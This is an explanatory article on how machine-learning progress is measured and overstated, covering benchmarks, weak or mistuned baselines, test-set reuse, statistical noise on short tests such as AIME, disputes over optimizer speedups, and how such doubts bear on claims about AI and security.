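# Doubts in machine-learning research about the speed of AI progress, and their bearing on security

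## What is claimed about the speed of AI progress, and what is doubted

Machine learning is a way of building programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. Most current artificial intelligence (AI) uses it, including the language models behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text. Researchers in the field track progress mainly through test scores. When scores rise quickly, companies, journalists and governments often conclude that AI is advancing quickly, and some also conclude that it will soon upset computer security or the military balance between states.

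Since about 2018, several machine-learning researchers have challenged the early steps of that reasoning. When they remeasured reported gains more carefully, many shrank or vanished. They criticize how the field tests its ideas and reports the results, but the best-known of these researchers accept that AI has improved a great deal.

By late 2026 that improvement is hard to miss. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed all 17 million lines the next day with several proof-checking programs. Also on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update from the evaluation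 nonprofit METR, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### How a machine-learning result comes about

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits published in 1998, shows the procedure in its simplest form. It holds 60,000 small pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, each labelled with the correct digit. A model is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the model gets most of the training pictures right. The researchers then run it on the test pictures, which they have kept out of training, and count the mistakes. A model that has only memorised the training pictures will do badly on this test.

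The count means little without a baseline, the older or simpler method that the new one is supposed to beat. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, reproduces the ranking that Yann LeCun, one of the makers of MNIST, kept on a personal website in February 1999. A plain linear classifier got 12% of the test digits wrong, or 1,200 of them. The best entry, a neural network called Boosted LeNet-4, got 0.7% wrong, or 70, which was then the state of the art, the best result reported on the test. Current methods get about 13 wrong, and researchers can no longer use MNIST to tell good methods apart, which they call saturation.

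A test of this kind is called a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists its four parts: a problem, a dataset split in two, a scoring rule and a public ranking. Researchers use a model's average error on a finite set of test examples to estimate the error it would make on endless new examples of the same sort. According to the paper, the estimate is good if the model's makers have not used the test data to build it, the test examples are independent random draws from the population of interest, and there are enough of them.

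The score also depends on tuning, which a table of results rarely shows. Every method has settings that the researcher must choose, such as the size of the network or how fast training changes its numbers, and tuning is the search for the ones that work best. If a researcher tunes a new method for weeks but runs the baseline with its old settings, they will probably report a gain whether or not the new idea is any good.

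### How benchmarks came to steer the field

The field of AI adopted benchmarks to curb exaggeration. Early researchers promised a great deal. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. By the mid-1980s many funders had lost patience. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, proposed to win them back with stricter evaluation. According to *Datasets*, the US standards institute NIST prepared shared recordings for Wayne's 1986 speech-recognition programme, and success was measured by performance on them. The first such dataset, TIMIT, came out on a CD-ROM in December 1988, with 630 speakers reading ten sentences each. Kenneth Ward Church, a specialist in language processing, later called the arrangement "glamour-and-deceit-proof".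 Church also recalled that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour.

(The order of events is in some dispute. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) has a DARPA speech test of 1987 helping to bring on the "AI winter", the long slump in funding. The other two histories put the loss of funding first and the tests second, which fits the stated purpose of Wayne's programme better.)

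University researchers took up the same habit at about the same time. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online, which let people compare their results on identical tasks. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes benchmark datasets as central to applied machine learning for decades afterwards.

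ImageNet, a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, made the practice famous. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and much of the field moved to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. A decade later language models had their own benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that heads of technology companies have quoted their models' MMLU scores to shareholders.

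Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, test sets should be kept hidden from researchers. Machine-learning researchers instead put theirs on the internet, where thousands of people tried idea after idea on the same examples, and the field still made progress.

### Three different claims

Claims about fast AI progress can be about methods, systems or consequences. A claim about methods is that a new technique does better than older ones at the same task. Most research papers make this kind of claim, and a fair test of it changes only the technique. A claim about systems is that the best AI available today can do more than the best of a year or two ago, for whatever reason, and one can check this by running both. A claim about consequences is that work, science or war will change quickly because of AI progress, and the evidence for this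 has to come largely from outside the laboratory.

The claim that methods have improved can be false even when the claim that systems have improved is true. In the 2010s researchers published a series of new network designs for language modelling, which at that time meant predicting the next word or character of a text, and each design had a better reported score than the last. In 2018 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned old and new designs with equal care, and a standard LSTM, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997, scored best. The gains had come from better tuning rather than from the new designs. Anyone who wanted a program that predicts text could still get a better one than before by using an old design with good settings.

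How an AI system got its abilities hardly matters to a security agency that wants to know what the system can do now, but it matters a good deal for forecasting. A steady supply of better designs is a much stronger reason to expect further gains than a single overdue round of tuning.

Readers can just as easily move from claims about AI systems to claims about their consequences without noticing. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) introduced the Riemann proof by saying that some people wonder whether it is the beginning of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. But a system can be outstanding at mathematics and still fall short at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard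 for its employees, including the two that top Epoch's own capabilities index. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect its effects to arrive slowly for reasons like this.

Others expect the reverse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence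 within a year. The doubling is a measurement, though outsiders cannot check it well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One can accept it and still doubt the superintelligence forecast, which also assumes that the acceleration will compound.

### The doubts of 2018

Two short papers gave the criticism its modern form. D. Sculley and colleagues presented one at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They called the pace of progress extraordinary but observed that experimental rigour had not kept up, and gave examples in which this neglect had slowed progress. They put much of the blame on incentives. In a passage that Jimmy Lin quotes in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2019), they describe a "research and publication culture that emphasizes wins", where a win normally means that a new method beats earlier ones on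 some benchmark. Lin, who works on search engines, suggested the blunter name "leaderboard chasing".

The other paper, Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, came out in July 2018 and describes four patterns of weak scholarship. One is presenting speculation as explanation. For example, in 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, a popular training technique, and attributed its success to reducing what they called internal covariate shift. They never said exactly how to measure this shift, and some later work suggests that their explanation is wrong, but other authors went on to repeat it as common knowledge.

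Another pattern is failing to identify the source of a gain. Lipton and Steinhardt's example is the language-modelling case above. Authors often change several things at once and skip the ablation study, in which they would remove each change separately to see which ones mattered.

Another problem is "mathiness", mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies. Early in Lipton's doctoral studies, an experienced colleague advised adding equations to a paper because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training procedure, included a theorem about a simpler class of problems than the paper mainly addressed, and the proof later turned out to be wrong.

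The remaining pattern, misuse of language, misleads people outside the field most. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI, but in many papers it now means accurate predictions on a particular dataset. Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning examined one such dataset in 2016 and found that a reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, and that only 2% required several. A newspaper that reports "human-level reading comprehension" based on such a test greatly overstates the result.

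Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples by hand, partly from their own papers, and disclaimed any attempt at a balanced view. Their essay therefore shows that the four patterns occur in well-regarded work, but doesn't estimate how often. It also credits the field with much better standards of reproducibility than it had ten years earlier. They suggest that the causes include rapid growth, too few experienced reviewers and rewards for short-term success. The first version of *Troubling Trends* lists complacency first, describing it as an attitude that strong results excuse weak arguments. They did not regard any of this as new. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned colleagues that "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone else will save us the trouble".

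The complaint has persisted even though the systems that prompted it have been superseded. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that the conferences still have no robust way to correct mistaken results once they are published. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) objects that the field still judges work by small leaderboard differences, which a change of test set can reverse.

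### From a test score to a claim about security

In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues offer a way to sort individual complaints, which do not on their own show how much they weaken a larger argument. They collected 107 papers that examine evaluation in areas of machine learning from image recognition to recommender systems, and found the same faults across fields. In recommender systems, most of the advances claimed over several years had failed to beat well-tuned older methods.

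Liao and colleagues divide the faults into two kinds. Faults of internal validity make the comparison unsound on the test itself, for example because the baseline didn't get a fair chance, test examples had slipped into the training data, or the test was too small. Faults of external validity mean that the gain doesn't carry over to other tests or to the task the test is meant to represent. A result can have internal validity but lack external validity. In one case they describe, a model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, and the score was correct. But most of the training pictures of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and the model had learned to spot the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20% on clinically relevant groups of patients without a drain. Researchers seldom collect the evidence that would expose such failures.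 In a sample of 103 benchmarking papers from 2016 to 2021, more than 65% used three datasets or fewer.

A claim about security lies further along the same path. Suppose a research group reports that its new method raises the share of software flaws an AI agent finds in a test from 40% to 50%, and a commentator infers that attackers will soon overwhelm defenders. The inference needs all of the following:

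1. The comparison is fair, and the ten points are more than luck or leaked answers.
2. The agent also finds more flaws in real software, under the conditions in which attackers work.
3. Gains of this kind will continue, at a known pace and from a source that will not soon run dry.
4. Attackers will put the agent to use faster than defenders can use the same agent to repair their systems.

A claim that AI will give one state a decisive military advantage requires further assumptions about armies and how rivals respond. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such assumptions to the spans of a bridge, because one failure can be enough to keep the argument from reaching its conclusion.

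The gains on ImageNet were largely real, although the exact scores held only for the original test pictures. Critics had long suspected that years of work on the same pictures had produced models fitted to them and little else. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their order stayed the same, and the newer models lost less than the older ones. If the critics had been right, the newer models should have lost more. Liao and colleagues found similarly little harm from reusing test sets on other popular benchmarks, most of them for classification.

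That is reassuring for claims about methods but less so for claims about security, which often depend on a model's absolute level of ability. Knowing that a model ranks above its predecessor does not tell us whether it can break into a particular network. According to Hardt, rankings have also become less dependable with language models. These models train on huge collections of web text, so an evaluator usually cannot tell how much material resembling the test they have already seen. And when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models to the list can change the order at the top.

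Flaws in the research on AI progress do not undermine every claim about security, because some claims do not rely on that research. An agency that has a current model attack a copy of the agency's network learns something about the danger directly, even if every paper about the methods used in that model compared them unfairly.

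## New methods compared with weak baselines

A reported gain is the difference between two scores, so it can come from a good new method or from a poor result for the old one. The old method can score too low even if nobody cheated.

### How an old method gets too low a score

Unequal tuning is the simplest cause. Several papers that proposed faster ways to train language models took their baseline settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) changed only the learning rate in that recipe, which determines how far each training step moves the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This made the old method up to twice as fast for a small model with 100 million parameters. A paper that left the baseline's learning rate unchanged could therefore have reported a doubling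 in speed for a new method that was no better than the old one.

The two methods may also be tested under different conditions. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (Hayler, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from relational learning, in which models make predictions from databases of linked tables. RelBench, the main benchmark there, freezes each database at a fixed date, but some methods also read later entries. On a database of Formula 1 results, where the test questions span three to six years, this gave those methods years of extra information. When one such model had to follow the benchmark's rule, its scores on both classification tasks fell by more than ten points, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

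Researchers also often copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper, because running a rival method again takes time and computing power. Hayler and colleagues admit to having done this themselves. In the papers that introduced two popular methods in their field, researchers tuned the new method but compared it with copied scores that an earlier team had obtained without tuning.

Lin (2018) pointed out an advantage of copying results from earlier papers. In language processing, each paper repeated the previous table and added a row, which made it hard to pick only weak baselines, as search researchers commonly did. But a copied result becomes outdated when somebody finds better settings for the old method or when the test changes. After RelBench's maintainers fixed a fault in one task in early 2026, the methods that Hayler and colleagues reran scored two to six points below their published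 results, so copying those results would overstate the old methods' performance.

Sometimes the baseline is just broken. In the second version of RelBench a standard method had scored 50%, the same as a coin toss, and Hayler and colleagues found that the program had fed it nothing but empty values during the test. (They have a stake in the matter, since their company's own method tops the ranking that they propose.)

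### Ten years of document search

Researchers who suspect such errors can check a whole field by collecting the scores that many papers have published for the same test and seeing whether those scores rise over the years. This takes little computing, but it works only where enough papers used the same test.

Document search was such a field. Since the 1990s researchers had used the collections of TREC, a series of contests with fixed documents and queries. They scored programs by mean average precision, a number between 0 and 1 that rises as relevant documents move up the list of results. For *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues examined eleven years of papers from one leading conference and five years from another, both ending in 2008. They found 108 papers that reported scores on these collections. A great many claimed significant improvements, yet the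 scores did not rise over the decade. Only three papers reported a score above that of the best automatic entry in the corresponding contest. Terrier, a search program that anyone could download, scored 0.248 on one much-used collection, and only four of the results published for that collection after Terrier's release in 2005 were better.

Many papers can report a gain while the field stands still if they compare their methods with weak baselines. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) found that the baselines were often worse than the median entry in the original contests. A program that weak is easy to improve, but the improvement may only supply something a strong program already has, in which case adding it to the strong program brings no gain. Tests of statistical significance don't guard against this, because they only show that the difference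 from the chosen baseline is larger than chance would normally produce.

The winner of a large contest may owe something to luck, which would make it an unfairly hard standard. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that some entries would stand out by chance. They were still surprised that so few papers did better, because the later researchers had up to ten more years and could study the old tests, while the original contestants worked without hindsight. The stagnation was not universal, as scores on a web search task from 2003 kept improving.

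The findings led to workshops on reproducibility, but ten years later researchers made the same complaint about neural networks. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) describes an experiment that added five recent neural models, one at a time, to a strong older search program. One of them produced a significant improvement.

### Recommender systems

One way to check a field is to run its methods again, though this takes a lot of work. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) did this for recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or articles based on what people have chosen before.

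They fixed a rule for selecting papers in advance so that they could not pick out weak ones. They took all 18 long papers from 2015 to 2018, at four leading conference series, that used deep learning to produce a ranked list of suggestions. They looked for each paper's code and data, and where something was missing they wrote to the researchers and waited 30 days. They could reproduce seven of the papers with reasonable effort. For those seven, they kept the original code and the settings reported as best, but separated out the scoring code so that they could apply it to other methods too. Then they added several simple methods and tuned each one with an automatic search over 35 combinations of settings.

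Six of the seven neural methods often performed worse than simple methods, such as recommending the most popular items to everybody or suggesting items that resemble those the user has already chosen.

CiteULike, a website where researchers saved articles, supplied one of the datasets. A neural method from 2015 placed 5.4% of the articles that users had really saved among its first 50 suggestions. A neural method from 2018 raised that to 7.7%, so its makers had improved on their predecessor. The method based on resemblance reached 18.4%. (The neural methods did come out ahead on some datasets, but only for lists of 100 suggestions or more, which few people would read.)

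If researchers compare each new neural method only with the previous one, the methods can keep improving without overtaking a simpler alternative. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues called this "phantom progress". For example, a neural method from 2017 had become a standard baseline for later papers, although a linear method from 2011, once tuned, slightly outperformed it on a popular dataset of film ratings.

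In another case, the problem was how the data had been split. A method from 2018 beat every simple method by a wide margin on the training and test sets of film ratings that its developers had shared. But that test set was skewed towards popular films far more than a random one would be. On new random splits, the method did about as badly as recommending the most popular films to everyone.

The seventh method, Mult-VAE, outperformed the simple methods by 10% to 20%. But it outperformed the linear method from 2011 by at most 5%, and on one common measure it had no lead.

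The study was not perfectly even-handed, because it searched for good settings for the baselines but ran the neural methods with their published ones. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues considered this appropriate because the data, program and scoring were the same as in the original papers, so the published settings should have been the best available. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), similarly found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

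### Image retrieval and smaller networks

In metric learning, researchers train a network to place similar pictures close together, so that a program can find other photographs of the same species of bird or the same model of car. Over four years, papers had claimed large gains, often more than doubling the accuracy of methods ten years older. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that many of the comparisons had been unequal from the start. Metric learning methods build on a network that has already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet. One widely cited paper from 2017 used ResNet50, while the methods it was compared with used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, the nearest match to a photograph of a bird was the right species 48.7% of the time with ResNet50 and 41.1% with GoogleNet.

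Small undisclosed details also affected the results. The code for one 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which the paper did not mention. According to a comment in the code, this raised the score on the bird pictures by two points. Most papers also checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest, so they were using the test pictures to help select the model.

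Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network, image processing and batch size, and used an automatic search to tune each one on data separate from the test set. Most methods performed about equally well, and the researchers described the improvement over the years as "marginal at best".

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. The methods were hard to compare because the papers tested them on 49 datasets and 132 network designs, in 195 combinations. The most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with just one. Some researchers had unknowingly reinvented work from around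 1990.

Blalock and colleagues are clear that pruning a network by simply removing its smallest parameters can shrink it a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy. But they could not tell which pruning method was best, or how much the field had progressed in thirty years.

### The Science article of 2020

These studies became known outside their fields in May 2020, when the journal Science ran a news article about them. The story even reached petroleum engineers through JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real*, which reproduces the article's opening.

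Sceptical results can be exaggerated as easily as the claims they correct. Blalock and colleagues wrote that progress in pruning was hard to determine. JPT reported "no clear evidence of performance improvements over a 10-year period", which is still defensible. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, a short summary for people in the AI business, presented this as a finding that pruning techniques had not improved in a decade. Musgrave's "marginal" gains were likewise reported as accuracy that "had not improved since 2006". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* then cited the stalled methods alongside a prediction that AI would disrupt companies and the economy less than many expected, though none of the studies had examined the economy.

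### Graph learning in 2026

The practice continued after the publicity. In 2024 McGreivy and Hakim examined papers that use machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe things like the flow of air or heat. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026), they found 76 papers that claimed their methods were faster than standard numerical methods, and 60 of those papers had understated what the standard methods could do.

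A more recent count, and the largest, comes from graph learning, which makes predictions about things joined by links, such as web pages or the atoms in a molecule. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Of the papers Ritzert could analyse this way, 67.1% reported at least one result significantly worse than one already on record for the same method.

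A shortfall matters more when it covers much of the distance to the state of the art. Ritzert therefore computes

|paper value − best published value| / |paper value − state of the art|.

Suppose a paper reports a baseline score of 70, but someone else has already reached 76 with the same method, and the record on the dataset is 80. The measure is then |70 − 76| / |70 − 80| = 6/10, or 60%, which means that 60% of the apparent gap between the baseline and the record is due to the paper's low baseline score. If the paper's new method scores 78, it appears to gain eight points over the baseline but is only two points better than the 76 already reached. The measure was at least 50% in 38.5% of cases.

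The figure of 67.1% makes the problem sound worse than it is, because the average paper in the collection has about 31 results and it is easy to find one that fell short. The share of individual results that fell short was much lower, at 29.6% even on the worst dataset. The best of many published values also partly reflects lucky random seeds. Where neither paper stated how much its scores varied, Ritzert counted any difference as significant, and the automatic extraction may have mixed results from tests with different rules. However, shortfalls were less common for a family of datasets with a public, hand-maintained leaderboard, as one would expect if part of the problem is that people don't know the better number.

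Ritzert's other finding is harder to dismiss. Researchers still use Cornell, an old dataset of linked web pages. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on it, every graph method scored below the best known result for a plain neural network that ignores the links.

### Understated starting points in language models

In some language-model research, the baseline is the same model before extra training with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and receives a reward for some of its answers. In 2025, several papers reported that this training greatly improved mathematical reasoning, even when the rewards were random. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers of this kind and concluded that the size of the improvement was unclear for most of them, because the papers had scored the original model far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model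 scored lower than the original model does when tested properly.

A language model can fail a mathematics test for reasons unrelated to mathematics. It may give the right answer in a format that the scoring program does not recognise, or reach a length limit before it finishes. Its score also depends on the amount of randomness in its word choice and on whether the prompt includes a few solved examples. Training may teach the model to cope with such things, which raises its score without improving its reasoning.

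The best-known of the seven papers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 500 competition problems. It reported gains of 28.8 percentage points from training with rewards for correct answers, 24.6 with rewards for wrong answers and 21.4 with random rewards. The paper put the model's score before this training at about 49%, but other groups had measured it at about 64%. Measured from 64%, the gain with random rewards would be about six points.

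That calculation assumes that the final score was right, but that score may also have been too low. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, which to their knowledge had not been released. A better test procedure might have raised the scores both before and after training, leaving the gain intact. So the reanalysis leaves the size of the gains unknown and does not show that they were zero. But if better test settings alone can raise the score as much as the training did, the higher score is not evidence of better reasoning.

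### The dispute over faster training

An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and AdamW has been the standard one for years. According to Wen and colleagues, over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, came from the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. A faster optimizer could therefore save a lot of money. Papers have claimed a speedup of 1.4 times for an optimizer called Soap and 2 times for Muon, Sophia and several others. A speedup of 2 times means that AdamW needs twice as much text to reach the same loss, which is the average prediction error.

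In a study first published in September 2025, Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten rival optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning all of them by the same procedure. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if the loss fell by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. In one example with AdamW, this lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. The procedure took too much computing to repeat for the largest models, so they fitted a curve to the best settings for the smaller models and extended it.

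No rival to AdamW reached a speedup of 2. The best speedup was 1.4 on the smallest models, and it fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the advantage no longer carried over to other tests. Models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% on a set of language and reasoning tasks, compared with 66.98% for those trained with Muon. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the trend and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Soap's developers had tuned AdamW separately for their own paper, and their more modest claim of a 1.4 speedup was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

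Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi published a second large comparison in the same month, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). They trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters and found that AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, whereas Wen and colleagues had found Muon and its relatives ahead. Wen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with small batches, which favour optimizers that average over many steps.

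Qiu, Chen and colleagues replied in December 2025 with *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They found that the optimizers Muon, Soap and Shampoo kept a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They attributed the decline in earlier studies to the way researchers carry settings from small models to large ones.

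A full search for the best settings on a large model takes too much compute, so researchers tune a small model and scale the settings up by a rule. The right rule depends on the optimizer. Qiu and colleagues derived theirs by requiring each adjustment to the parameters to change every layer's output by about the same amount, however wide the network is. For most of the layers that Muon trains, this means keeping the learning rate constant as the layers widen. They found that weight decay, a second setting that pulls the parameters towards zero, should be inversely proportional to the width. When they gave Muon the rule that suits AdamW, in which both settings shrink with width, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1. The advantage also faded quickly when they didn't scale the settings.

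If that is what happened in the earlier study, the error was the reverse of the usual one, with the new methods tuned badly and the old one tuned well. There is some evidence for this. Wen and colleagues checked their extended curve with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but they describe this check only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving the learning rate and the weight decay on their larger models, for all four optimizers, and never got a better result. Still, the two groups used different text and batch sizes, and Qiu and colleagues concede that such differences make the studies hard to reconcile fully. Wen and colleagues' October 2026 version still gives 1.1.

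The disagreement over speedups is about a small difference in loss. Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, roughly as L ∝ C^(−0.05), where L is the loss and C the amount of computing. A small percentage change in loss therefore corresponds to a percentage change in computing about 1/0.05 = 20 times as large. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in loss amounts to about 40% in computing. By the same formula, a speedup of 1.4 lowers the loss by about 1.7% and a speedup of 1.1 lowers it by about 0.5%, a difference of about 1.2% of the loss. Better settings for AdamW lowered the loss by nearly as much, 1.1%, in the tuning example above.

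So the claimed twofold speedups do not hold up against a well-tuned AdamW at these model sizes, but both sides support a 1.4-fold speedup on small models. Whether that speedup lasts in larger models is an open question, though Qiu and colleagues have the better evidence up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### What happens beyond the reach of these studies

The largest models are hundreds of times bigger than any in this dispute. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with a variant of Muon, which shows that the method can be used at that size. Measuring how much Moonshot saved would require training the model again with a well-tuned AdamW. The comparison by Semenov and colleagues already took about 30,000 hours of processor time for models less than a thousandth of the size.

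Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders cannot check how those methods were compared with baselines. Nobody has measured whether the companies' own comparisons are more careful than those in papers, but it is reasonable to guess that they are, because a company that adopts a useless method wastes computing power, while a weak baseline can help a researcher get published.

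Re-comparisons are also a poor guide to whether the best systems are improving, because they leave out gains from more data and larger networks. Most of the methods in these studies were similar, so their roughly equal performance does not rule out a larger advance such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

Search engines improved substantially just as the criticism was at its height. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text that researchers could then adapt to search. Two months later Lin published the complaint about "neural hype" and weak baselines. Within another year, programs built on BERT had improved search so much that Lin withdrew the charge in an essay called *The neural hype, justified!* (2021).

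## Chance, selection and leaderboard rankings

Even if a researcher tunes an old and a new method with equal care, the new one may score higher by luck. A test has a limited number of questions, and the same model would have scored somewhat differently on another set of similar questions. Its score is an estimate of the share of such questions it can solve, with a margin of error like an opinion poll's.

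### How far a score can be off

Suppose that a model can solve a share p of all questions of some kind, and that a test contains n of them, chosen at random. Statisticians call the typical distance between the score and p the standard error. It equals

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model that solves 30% of 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.084, or about 8 percentage points. On roughly one such test in three, the model's score would differ from its true level by more than that. With 3,000 questions the standard error would be 0.8 points, since a test needs a hundred times as many questions to be ten times more precise.

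A comparison is even less certain, because both scores contain errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two such models' scores is √2 times that of a single score, or about 12 points. The new model would then need a lead of about 23 points to meet the usual standard of significance. Giving both models the same questions reduces the required lead, because questions that are unusually hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

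Short tests are common. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest that researchers use to test mathematical reasoning, has 30 questions a year. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a question on one run and miss it on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by running nine small models 20 times each and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes those chance choices. On the 2024 AIME questions and on another contest with 40 questions, scores varied by 5 to 15 points. The paper calls this range a standard deviation, but none of the standard deviations in its main results is above nine points, so the range is probably closer to the gap between a model's worst and best runs. The same model's score also differed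 by up to eight points between five computing clusters.

They then retested models whose makers had reported gains from reinforcement learning. Many of these started from a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large reasoning model R1. That starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs. The makers of three models called OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the retest the three averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Most of the other models trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model showed no clear improvement either.

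Hochlehnert and colleagues illustrate the problem by showing that the new models' averages all fall within the range of the starting model's single runs. That is a strict standard, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. One of the models, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0%, which is within that range, yet they accept its gain as real because it improved across their tests. A gain that is not statistically significant on 30 questions may also be real but too small for the test to detect.

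Other gains were far too large to be luck. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions to make OpenThinker2, and scores rose from 12.3% to 53.0% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 41.0% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning also helped models that had not yet had much other training. It raised one such model's score on a set of 500 problems from 64.3% to 79.4%, and with that many problems the standard error is about 2 points.

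Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on short tests, but this removes only part of the error. For DeepSeek's small model, which scored 28.7%, the formula above gives a standard error of 8.3 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 4.8. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the choice of the 30 questions, which are the same in every run, so averaging ten runs reduces the total standard error only to about 7 points. A researcher needs more questions to measure how good the model is at contest mathematics in general, and not just at the 2024 AIME.

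### The best of many attempts

Errors of this kind are as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but selecting the highest of several scores favors the errors that raise it. Suppose ten versions of a model can each solve 30% of the questions, and each is tested once on 30 questions. On average, the best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard errors, or 13 points, above the true level. A researcher who reports only that score would then report about 43% for a version that is no better than the other nine.

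The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts. It averages about 0.6 standard errors for the best of two, 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.2 for the best of fifty. It is also smaller if the choice of questions helps or hurts every version equally. If someone reran DeepSeek's small model ten times on the same 30 questions and kept the best run, the excess would be about 7 points, because only the 4.8-point variation between runs would matter.

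This can happen without anyone intending it. Researchers try several prompts, settings or stages of training and keep what works. In the image-retrieval papers, for example, they checked the test score during training and reported the highest. Keeping the best version is reasonable, since it may really be better, but it is a mistake to report the score used to select it as if it came from a new test.

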